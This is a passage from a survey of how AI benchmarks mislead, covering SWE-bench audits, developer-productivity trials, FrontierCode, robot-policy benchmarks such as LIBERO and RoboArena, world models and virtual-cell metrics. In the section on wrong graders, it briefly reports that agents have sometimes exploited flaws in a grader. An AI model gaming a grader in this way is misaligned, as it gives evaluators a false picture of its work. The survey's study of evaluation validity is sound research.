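| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by either standard, but GPT-5 drops from second when judged by tests to joint last when judged by maintainers. Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet also swap places. The time horizons based on maintainers' judgments are very rough because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to fit the curve well. METR treats only the overall drop as a firm result.

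GPT-5's fall still has a plausible cause. The top three models were within three patches of each other on the tests, and METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A buyer who saw a near-tie on SWE-bench Verified might have chosen the cheaper model without learning about this difference. The gap between 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 was wide enough to remain when maintainers judged the patches.

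The newest of the five models, Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap is a poor guide to the size of the gap for agents of late 2026. METR found weak evidence that test scores had been rising faster than maintainers' scores, but the difference mostly disappeared when it analyzed only models that were the best available at their release.

### Do developers finish sooner?

A patch that needs another 26 minutes of work might still save time, or it might take longer to check and repair than to write from scratch. To find out, researchers have to time people working with and without AI.

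Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this for METR. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for each one the researchers in effect tossed a coin to decide whether the programmer could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is

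*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so a negative *S* means that AI saved time. The researchers adjusted it for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of 38 to 39%. The measured *S* was +19%, meaning tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect on their own work, so users' impressions are a poor check on a benchmark.

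Earlier experiments found that AI tools saved time. In one, people with AI finished 56% faster, but they were writing a basic web server to pass tests they could see. The METR programmers already knew their large codebases very well, which left less for an assistant to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the METR result to the many programmers who lack that familiarity.

The 2025 slowdown may not apply to current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished 18% faster with AI (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits finished 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero.

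AI probably saved more time than the trial measured. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people for which AI saved the most time. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from joining. METR believes that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its figures very weak evidence of how much.

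*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. The programmers' predictions may therefore be of some use in deciding which tasks to give to an agent.

Both trials compared working with AI to working without it, which SWE-bench does not do. They did not compare models with one another, because programmers in the AI group could use whatever they liked. At the time of the first trial, the best models could complete 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, but experienced programmers were still slower when they used them.

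### When the grader is wrong

In the examples so far, the tests correctly showed whether the code worked but didn't check anything else. Tests can also be wrong about whether code works. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways this can happen. A benchmark lacks *task validity* if an agent can succeed without the ability being tested, or can't succeed even with it. It lacks *outcome validity* if the grader passes failed work or rejects good work.

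They turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with how they reported results. For instance, the airline part of τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader counted a request as correctly refused if the agent had changed nothing, so a program that always returned an empty answer scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Agents themselves have also sometimes exploited flaws in a grader, and testers now try to detect and exclude such runs.

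Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that SWE-bench Verified's tests had accepted wrong patches, which made 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard incorrect. Neighbouring entries are often only a few tasks apart, so a few wrongly accepted patches can reorder them.

### OpenAI drops the benchmark it had cleaned up

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

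They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required details missing from the issue. For example, one hidden test loads a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features the issue didn't describe. One task shows the agent a single SymPy issue, but the human patch fixed three issues, and the tests check all of them.

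The audited tasks were among the hardest for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. There may be more among the tasks that OpenAI did not audit. If no model could fairly pass those 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84%. A model at 80.9% would be only about 3 points below that limit, so the benchmark would be close to saturation well below 100%.

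Some models passed the unfair tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, which is slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. On one of these tasks, the tests required a new setting that the issue didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added that setting around version 4.1.

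To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced some of the human patches or details of the task text. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This is not very surprising, because the projects and their fixes had been public for years.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The audit gives good reasons to distrust small differences between leading models, but it doesn't show that their order was wrong. Showing that would require knowing how much each model gained from contamination, and OpenAI gives no such figures. If all three gained about equally, their order would have stayed the same, as Xiao and Cheng argued for leaderboards in general.

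SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, has longer tasks from a wider set of projects, but the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited it in the same way, AI agents with human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark.

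If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%. One that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those have tests that are too lenient, so an incomplete fix passes. Others require something the issue doesn't mention, and a model can pass them only by guessing or remembering what the tests check for.

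### Writing down what a maintainer would accept

OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new benchmarks from scratch. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had already built one. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

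The maintainers also wrote the grading rules. Some rules are *blockers*, faults that would make the maintainer refuse to merge. A patch that breaks any blocker scores zero. A patch that clears them all gets a score based on how many of the other rules it meets, such as those on style and readability. The grader checks these rules in several ways:

- It runs ordinary tests, after a language model has adapted some of them to the names and wording the agent chose. A correct patch then doesn't fail for calling a function something else.
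- It runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.
- It checks which files the agent changed and by how much.
- A language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written standards.

One task asks for a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function correctly but used it only for the first line of each multi-line warning, and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users see the same output, but if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line of each will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

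FrontierCode is closer to real review than SWE-bench, but no maintainer reads the patches it scores. Instead, it predicts maintainers' decisions from rules they wrote in advance. Real decisions are less predictable. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. Another maintainer might have accepted the warning function. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, based on their own measurements, but they describe this in one place as fewer bad patches accepted and in another as fewer misjudgements of any kind.

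In the first results, from June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8%. Because the three sets are nested, simple subtraction gives approximate scores for each third of the tasks:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
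| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |

The models rank in the same order in every row, but the size of the lead varies. On the easiest third, the difference is eight points, which a buyer might accept in return for a lower price. On the middle third, Opus scores about twice as high. These figures are approximate because Lu and colleagues report each model at its best-scoring reasoning setting, which may differ between sets.

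### Private tasks in the Intelligence Index

Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private to avoid contamination. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index, its main composite index for language models, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. It said the aim was to prevent gaming. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because of saturation. Its index for decision models changed in a similar way.

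Version 5 of the index followed on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of tests with private tasks or answers to 60% and gave coding a quarter of the total weight. FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks, makes up 15% of the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents carry out 66 tasks through a command line, makes up 10%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is public, and its grader only runs tests.

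Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench, with 67%, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first on another, FrontierCode, with 46%. The best open model on FrontierCode was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 28%. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi as an open model, although its developer has not yet released it for download, so Kimi must have scored 28% or less on FrontierCode, at least 18 points behind Claude.

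Kimi's scores would show this pattern if it writes working code that maintainers would refuse, if the public Terminal-Bench tasks were in its training data, or if it is simply better at command-line work than at changing large projects. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The order at the top of FrontierCode is also uncertain. Three models tied for second place at 42%, and with 132 tasks, a four-point lead could easily be due to chance.

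The new index also widened the gap between the leader and the best open model from 3 points to 12. Harder tasks and new weights explain at least as much of this change as any inflated scores that private tests exposed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the two tests with the widest gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are both public. Together they account for about 7 of the 12 points.

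The harness also matters. Cognition's leaderboard ran models in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Artificial Analysis runs every model on FrontierCode in a single harness of its own. Using one harness makes the comparison between models fairer, but a company that buys Claude Code or Codex gets the model and the harness together.

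Budgets can change the ranking too. Opus 5.5 leads the whole index with 58 points at its maximum reasoning setting, which costs $10.04 per task. At its lowest setting it scores 35 and costs $0.98. GPT-6.1 Sol, in third place, scores 55 at its maximum setting and costs $1.27, so a buyer who can spend only that much per task would get 20 points more from it than from Opus 5.5.

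## Robot control models and world models in simulation and in physical tasks

A computer can check a coding agent's patch in minutes, but checking a robot's work requires somebody to set out the objects, watch the robot try, and put everything back for the next attempt.

A *robot control model* turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the coaster", into movements. Researchers also call it a *policy*. Most current control models are *vision-language-action models*, which build on models that handle images and text. A *world model* predicts what a camera will see next after an action, usually by generating video. A robot can use a world model to compare possible movements before making one, and a developer can use it in place of the real world to test a control model.

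Physical trials are slow and expensive. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 30 full-time operators and took 41 days to run 5,699 paired trials. Physical trials are also hard to repeat. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a success rate can swing from 0% to 100% with the same model, task and objects. A simulator can reproduce a scene exactly and run many copies at once. Researchers therefore tested control models mostly in simulators at first, and they often judged world models by how their videos looked.

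### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced the simulated benchmark on which most developers of control models now report results. Its 130 household-style tasks were meant for research on lifelong learning, in which a robot builds on old skills as it learns new ones. Developers of vision-language-action models use 40 of these tasks, in four groups of ten, to compare their models. They usually give a model 50 attempts at each task, or 2,000 in all.

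By October 2026 the best reported success rate on LIBERO was 98.6%, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% for a new model. With 2,000 attempts per model, the standard error of this 0.4-point difference is also about 0.4 points, so LIBERO scores do not reliably separate the top models.

The scores are so high partly because the test tasks are also the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each task has the same instruction, background, objects and goal in training and testing. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A model can therefore succeed by repeating the movements it learned for each scene.

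### Moving the camera

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Each version changed one of seven things: the layout of the objects, the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the amount of image noise. Some changes were modest, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, and others were larger, such as moving it up to twice as far away. The finished benchmark has 10,030 variants. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the models.

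| Model | LIBERO | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 69.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 53.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 61.6 |
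| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 15.6 |

All ten models did much worse on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO, but their order stayed broadly similar. The *Spearman's rank correlation* between the two rankings is 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed. The main exception is π0-FAST, which rose from eighth place to fourth, overtaking π0 and UniVLA.

LIBERO can also hide the effect of a design choice, such as leaving out the camera on the robot's wrist. A version of OpenVLA-OFT that uses only the camera watching the scene scored just two points lower on LIBERO than the version that uses both. But when Fei and colleagues moved the scene camera, the one-camera version succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the two-camera version.

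Part of the fall comes from narrow training data. When Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT_m further on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate with a new starting pose was still only 30.3%.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus scores. OpenVLA-OFT dropped 27.5 points, while the model in *ΔWAM* dropped 10.4 points to 87.8%, though its success rate still fell to 60.9% when the camera was moved. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. It did worst with new starting poses (60.8%) and moved cameras (65.7%).

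Small leads on LIBERO are a poor guide to robustness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that trailed OpenVLA-OFT_m by nine points on LIBERO but matched it on LIBERO-Plus. The model succeeded in only 9.8% of the tasks with a moved camera, and for a buyer who can't keep the camera fixed, that score is more useful than the average.

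### Models that ignored the instruction

Rewording the instruction reduced performance less than most other changes. This could mean that the models understand language well, or that they barely use it. To find out, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. On the tasks that involve picking out an object, its success rate hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to carry on with the original task.

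Zhou and colleagues found the same behaviour in more extreme tests. They replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", and the model picked up the salad dressing anyway. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there, the arm picked up the soup.

If a scene always comes with the same task in training, a model can work out what to do from the image alone, without learning what the instruction means. A score on the LIBERO benchmark can't distinguish such a model from one that follows instructions. The difference matters in a kitchen, where people ask for different things in the same room.

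LIBERO-PRO turns these checks into a benchmark by varying the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues report success rates above 90% on standard LIBERO for OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, though Fei and colleagues measured only 76.5% for OpenVLA. On LIBERO-PRO, nearly all the scores collapsed when the objects' positions or the task changed. The highest score among the exceptions was π0.5's 38% on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two models scored zero.

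How much the success rate falls depends on how far the testers move things. π0 still succeeded about 70% of the time under the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus, which include adding irrelevant objects as well as moving the target. In LIBERO-PRO, its success rate fell to zero once the target had moved more than 0.2 distance units in the simulator. Neither benchmark measures how much objects move in a typical home or factory, so neither result can be used to estimate the fall a buyer would see there.

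The harder tests may not stay hard for long. *RoboAuto* (2026) describes a system that searches for a working control program. The system averaged 87.4% over 83 settings from LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and a third simulated benchmark.

### A simulator matched to a real robot

LIBERO does not reproduce any particular laboratory. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a simulator built to match a specific laboratory could predict which control models would do best there. Their simulator, SIMPLER, tests models trained on real robot data and runs about seven times as fast as trials on the real robot.

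To match the movements, the group took recordings of a real arm, replayed the same commands in the simulator, and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until both arms followed nearly the same path. They then matched the appearance by putting a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, copying textures from photographs onto the objects, and adjusting the colours of the arm.

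To measure the result, they used two statistics. *Pearson's correlation* is 1 when real and simulated success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| × *w*ᵢⱼ )

Here *N* is the number of models, *R*ᵢ is the real success rate of model *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks models *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three models succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the first two, the models' worst ranking errors are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so the MMRV is 0.03. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is 0.30. Spearman's correlation would be the same in both cases, although only the second error would matter much to a buyer.

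Li and colleagues compared six versions of control models on three kinds of task, such as picking up a drink can and opening a drawer:

| Way of predicting real success | Pearson correlation | MMRV (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, matched to the real scene | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| SIMPLER, average over scenes with random changes in appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Error in predicting the movements in recorded demonstrations | 0.308 | 0.375 |

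An MMRV of 0.056 means that the simulator's worst ranking error for each model corresponded, on average, to a difference of less than six percentage points in real performance. This is good evidence that simulation can rank models in the same order as real tests when researchers match the simulator to the setting where the models will be used.

However, the six versions were fairly easy to rank, because three were the same model, RT-1, at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. A wide spread of ability raises a Pearson correlation even if the simulator can't distinguish between the good models. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that this statistic becomes unstable when models have similar real success rates, and recommends reporting rank measures as well.

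The visual matching also has to be thorough. On the drawer tasks, matching the background and the drawer but not the arm gave an MMRV of 0.142, worse than the 0.087 with no visual matching. Matching all three lowered it to 0.050. One model, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions. This suggested that the model would also be unusually sensitive to the look of a real arm, and Li and colleagues confirmed that it was by wrapping the real arm in gift paper.

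Researchers disagree about how well simulation ranks models across a wide range of places. NVIDIA reports that rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with those from real robots in RoboArena, a network of university laboratories. NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 was only 19th on the RoboLab leaderboard, so the benchmark does not obviously favour the company. *AnyRank* (2026), however, describes existing simulators and video world models as only weak predictors of real performance when there are many, diverse starting conditions.

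### Blind pairs in RoboArena

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, adapted the idea of Chatbot Arena to real robots. Laboratories at seven universities used the same type of robot arm, but each tester chose the place, the objects and the task. A comparison went as follows:

1. A central server picked two control models at random and hid their names from the tester.
2. The tester arranged a scene and wrote an instruction.
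3. The first model tried the task. The tester restored the scene as closely as possible, and the second model tried.
4. The tester gave each model a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why.

Both models work in the same scene within a short time, so dim light or an awkward table affects both. The group combined 612 such comparisons into a ranking, much as Arena does with votes on chat models, but adjusted for differences in task difficulty.

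To check this ranking, the testers also ran the other five models on every task, making 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from pairs matched these full results more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per model did. The comparison favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full results came from the same scenes and tasks as the pairs. It still suggests that a fixed set of tasks in a few places can misrank models meant to work anywhere.

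π0-FAST came first of the seven models, ahead of π0. The two models' results in the other tests show which simulations agreed with the real robots:

| Test | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus (simulated) | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| RoboLab (simulated, 420 attempts each) | 6.4% | 23.3% |
| RoboArena (real robots) | Lower | First of seven |

Only LIBERO, a saturated simulated test with familiar scenes, ranked π0 ahead. A simulated test with varied scenes ranked the two models in the same order as RoboArena. Training data may explain part of the reversal between LIBERO and RoboArena, because the versions tested in RoboArena had learned from a large set of real demonstrations.

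RoboArena had grown to 15 models by the ranking in *AnyRank*. Dream-Zero was first after 58 comparisons, but its rating of 1.23 ± 0.31 was uncertain enough that a close rival could overtake it with more trials.

### How testers changed the score in RoboChallenge

RoboChallenge takes a more centralised approach. Yakefu and colleagues, at the robotics company Dexmal and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, put ten robots of four types online. Developers run their models on their own computers and control the robots remotely. The first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, with ten attempts at each. At launch in October 2025, a version of π0.5 adapted separately to each task led with a success rate of about 43%. Its results ranged from 0% on watering a plant to 100% on stacking bowls.

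Before opening the service, the group studied how the people running a test affect its result. They had three kinds of tester run the same models:

- Experienced testers had helped record the demonstrations and tried to place objects as they had then.
- New testers had only the written instructions, and their results varied more.
- The models' own developers got the highest success rates. They noticed where a model tended to succeed and placed objects there on later attempts, in a way that looked random.

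RoboChallenge now has testers set up each scene by moving the objects until the live camera picture lines up with an overlaid starting image from a recorded demonstration. This method gave steadier results than relying on experienced testers. The group also designed a blind procedure in which a computer picks the model after the tester has set up the scene, but had not yet put it into use when the report came out.

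Another weakness is that the organisers can't see which model a developer is running. Someone who claims to have one general model could use a different model for each task, or even steer the robot by hand. The organisers trust developers to be honest and encourage them to publish their models.

*RoboChallenge Annual Report* (Chen, 2026) reports that the robots had made 41,969 attempts by May 2026. In the track for general models, which have to learn many tasks at once, π0.5 scored 17.7% at launch. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives 45% for its own model and 37% for the next best, DM0. With 300 attempts per model, the eight-point difference is about two standard errors, so the order is probably right.

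### Different robots, different winners

RoboColosseum, the 2026 test with 5,699 paired trials, covered more places and more types of robot than RoboArena. Nguyen and colleagues ran trials at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They tested five robot control models and three general AI models working as agents. In the open track, the systems had no training for the specific task, and testers made blind comparisons between pairs of systems.

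No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories. Success fell from 30.7% on the tasks that testers rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. These figures are far below LIBERO scores, but the tasks are also different and often harder, so the gap does not isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality.

In the *fine-tune track*, every control model learned from the same 100 demonstrations of each task and then attempted it 25 times. The table shows average success over five tasks for each of three robots: a cheap single arm, a research-grade single arm and a pair of arms.

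| Model | SO-101 (cheap arm) | Franka (research arm) | Bimanual-YAM (two arms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% |

G0.5 came last on the research arm and second on the pair of arms. GR00T came first on the cheap arm and last on the pair, where testers stopped one of its five tasks after nine attempts for safety and counted the remaining attempts as failures. On a fourth robot, a walking humanoid, no model completed any task. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 for no overall agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.24 across the four robots. Each robot had its own tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

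A model's rank in the open track also poorly predicted its rank after training. On the research arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five control models in the open track but first after training. Spearman's correlation between the two tracks was −0.20, −0.40 and 0.20 on the three robots. With only five models, such values could easily arise by chance. The tracks also used different tasks and starting versions of the models. A buyer who plans to train a model on demonstrations should therefore test it after that training.

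MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score among control models in all six categories of the open track. Several members of the RoboColosseum team had also worked on MolmoAct2, and all the control models used on two of the robots had been trained on data collected for MolmoAct2. The blind trials protect against favouritism by testers, but not against any advantage from those data.

A stable ranking required many trials. Rankings from random samples of about 1,100 paired trials put 90% of model pairs in the same order as the full data, and reaching 95% took about 4,750 trials. When the group split the sites into two halves, the rankings from the two halves agreed on about 85% of model pairs for the research arm and the two-armed robot. They agreed on only 59% for the cheap arm, where chance would give 50%, so its open-track ranking may not hold at other sites.

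One surprising result from simulation partly carried over to real robots. *RoboDojo* (2026) set up a simulated leaderboard and a real one, with expert human operators as a baseline on the real robots. In September, the general language model GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the simulated part with a 22.5% success rate, ahead of 40 robot control models, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026). In RoboColosseum's trials on real robots, GPT-6 Astra averaged 11 percentage points more task progress than the control models it faced. Claude Opus 5.5 led by 12.1 points, but Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5, so the result doesn't extend to all general models.

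Simulated scores have risen quickly since then. In November, *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) reported a 57.7% success rate on the same simulated benchmark for a system that directs a robot through an AI agent. In August, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) had reported 17.1% for π0.5 on RoboDojo's real robots. The two figures are for different systems, so they can't show how much of Auriga's gain would carry over to real robots.

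### Realistic video and useful predictions

A world model can generate a realistic video of the wrong event. If a robot is about to push a cup to the left and the model shows the cup sliding smoothly to the right, the mistake will not lower the video's score for picture quality. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark to measure physical accuracy separately from realism. The six video models tested, including Sora, Runway and Pika, showed very limited physical accuracy, which was unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

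Those models are now old, but the results of a 2026 benchmark, *WorldArena*, are similar. The commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest scores for visual and aesthetic quality but showed little improvement on the measures specific to robots. World models built for robots did better on measures of structure and interaction.

A model that generates physically accurate short clips may still not be useful to a robot. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes *open-loop* tests, which check a model's predictions for given actions, from *closed-loop* tests, in which an agent acts on the predictions and then needs new predictions. In a closed loop, small prediction errors add up from step to step, as small mistakes did when decision models chose an agent's actions.

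*World-in-World* (2025) introduced a closed-loop benchmark that measures task success in four simulated environments. Every world model used the same planning method and received actions in a standard form, so differences in results came mainly from the world models. Good visual quality did not guarantee success. Controllability, meaning whether the predicted video followed the agent's proposed action, mattered more. Further training on recorded actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. A ranking based on how videos look is therefore a weak guide to choosing a world model for planning.

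*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models as simulators, draws the same lesson from World-in-World. It also describes a stricter test, RoboWM-Bench, which extracts the robot's movements from a generated video and checks whether a robot can carry them out. A video in which the gripper passes through a handle would fail this test even if the image were sharp.

A world model can also replace a simulator in tests of control models. The control model sees a generated image and chooses a movement, and the world model generates what comes next. *ProWorld* (2026) compared success rates in such generated worlds with real ones for 12 combinations of a control model and a task:

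| World model | Pearson correlation with real success | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |

ProWorld still overestimated the success rates of weak control models. Its developers fitted the line *y* = 0.82*x* + 10.5, where *x* is the real success rate and *y* the predicted one, both in percent. A control model with a real success rate of 10% would have a predicted rate of about 19%. Before the developers added failed attempts to the training data, the predicted rate would have been 26%.

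The correlations reflect differences between tasks as well as differences between control models. A world model could score well partly by predicting which tasks are hard for every control model, and that would not help a buyer choose a control model.

*AnyRank* reports a more direct test of ranking, using Ctrl-World and seven control models from RoboArena in 40 randomly chosen scenes. Ctrl-World's results correlated strongly with real progress overall, but mainly because one control model was much worse than the rest. Neither Ctrl-World nor a sample of 20 real trials per model gave much indication of how to rank the other six.

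## Cell models whose early scores simple methods matched

Biologists also hope to replace many slow physical trials with predictions. To learn how a cell responds when a gene stops working, a laboratory must grow the cells, switch the gene off and measure the result, then start again for the next gene or type of cell. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Developers of *single-cell foundation models*, often called virtual cells, train a model on gene activity in millions of individual cells, then use it to predict how a cell would respond to losing a gene or receiving a drug.

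Laboratories measure a gene's *expression*, or how active it is, by counting the RNA molecules a cell has made from it. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a cell, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug.

### Why early scores looked high

Perturbing one gene in the laboratory barely changes the expression of most others. Palla points out in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that a model that always predicts the same values will therefore score well on any metric that only compares predicted and real expression.

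Correlation has this problem badly, because genes differ far more from one another than any of them changes. Suppose that normal expression has a standard deviation of 2 across genes on a log scale, and that the changes after a perturbation have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to the normal levels. The correlation between the cell before and the cell after is then

2 / √(2² + 0.2²) = 0.995

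A forecast of "no change" gets this score without using any biology. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze's *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (2025), a set of workshop slides, lists the drawback of this metric as being "typically very close to 1".

A common remedy is *Pearson delta*, the correlation between the predicted and real changes from untreated cells. A forecast of "no change" gets no credit on this metric, but forecasting the same average response for every perturbation still does well. This is because perturbed cells often differ from untreated ones in shared ways, such as signs of stress, whichever gene the laboratory targeted. If the shared part of the response varies as much across the measured genes as the part specific to one perturbation, the average response scores about 0.71 (1/√2). *Systema* compared simple averages with three established models on ten datasets and found that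 the averages performed about as well as the models.

Developers did not always include the average in their own tests. In its single-gene tests, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared an early model, GEARS, with a prediction of no change, a method based on a network of gene interactions, and an older model, CPA.

### Adding two effects together

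When a laboratory perturbs two genes at once, there is another simple forecast, the *additive baseline*. For each gene it predicts

*y*(A and B) = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(untreated)

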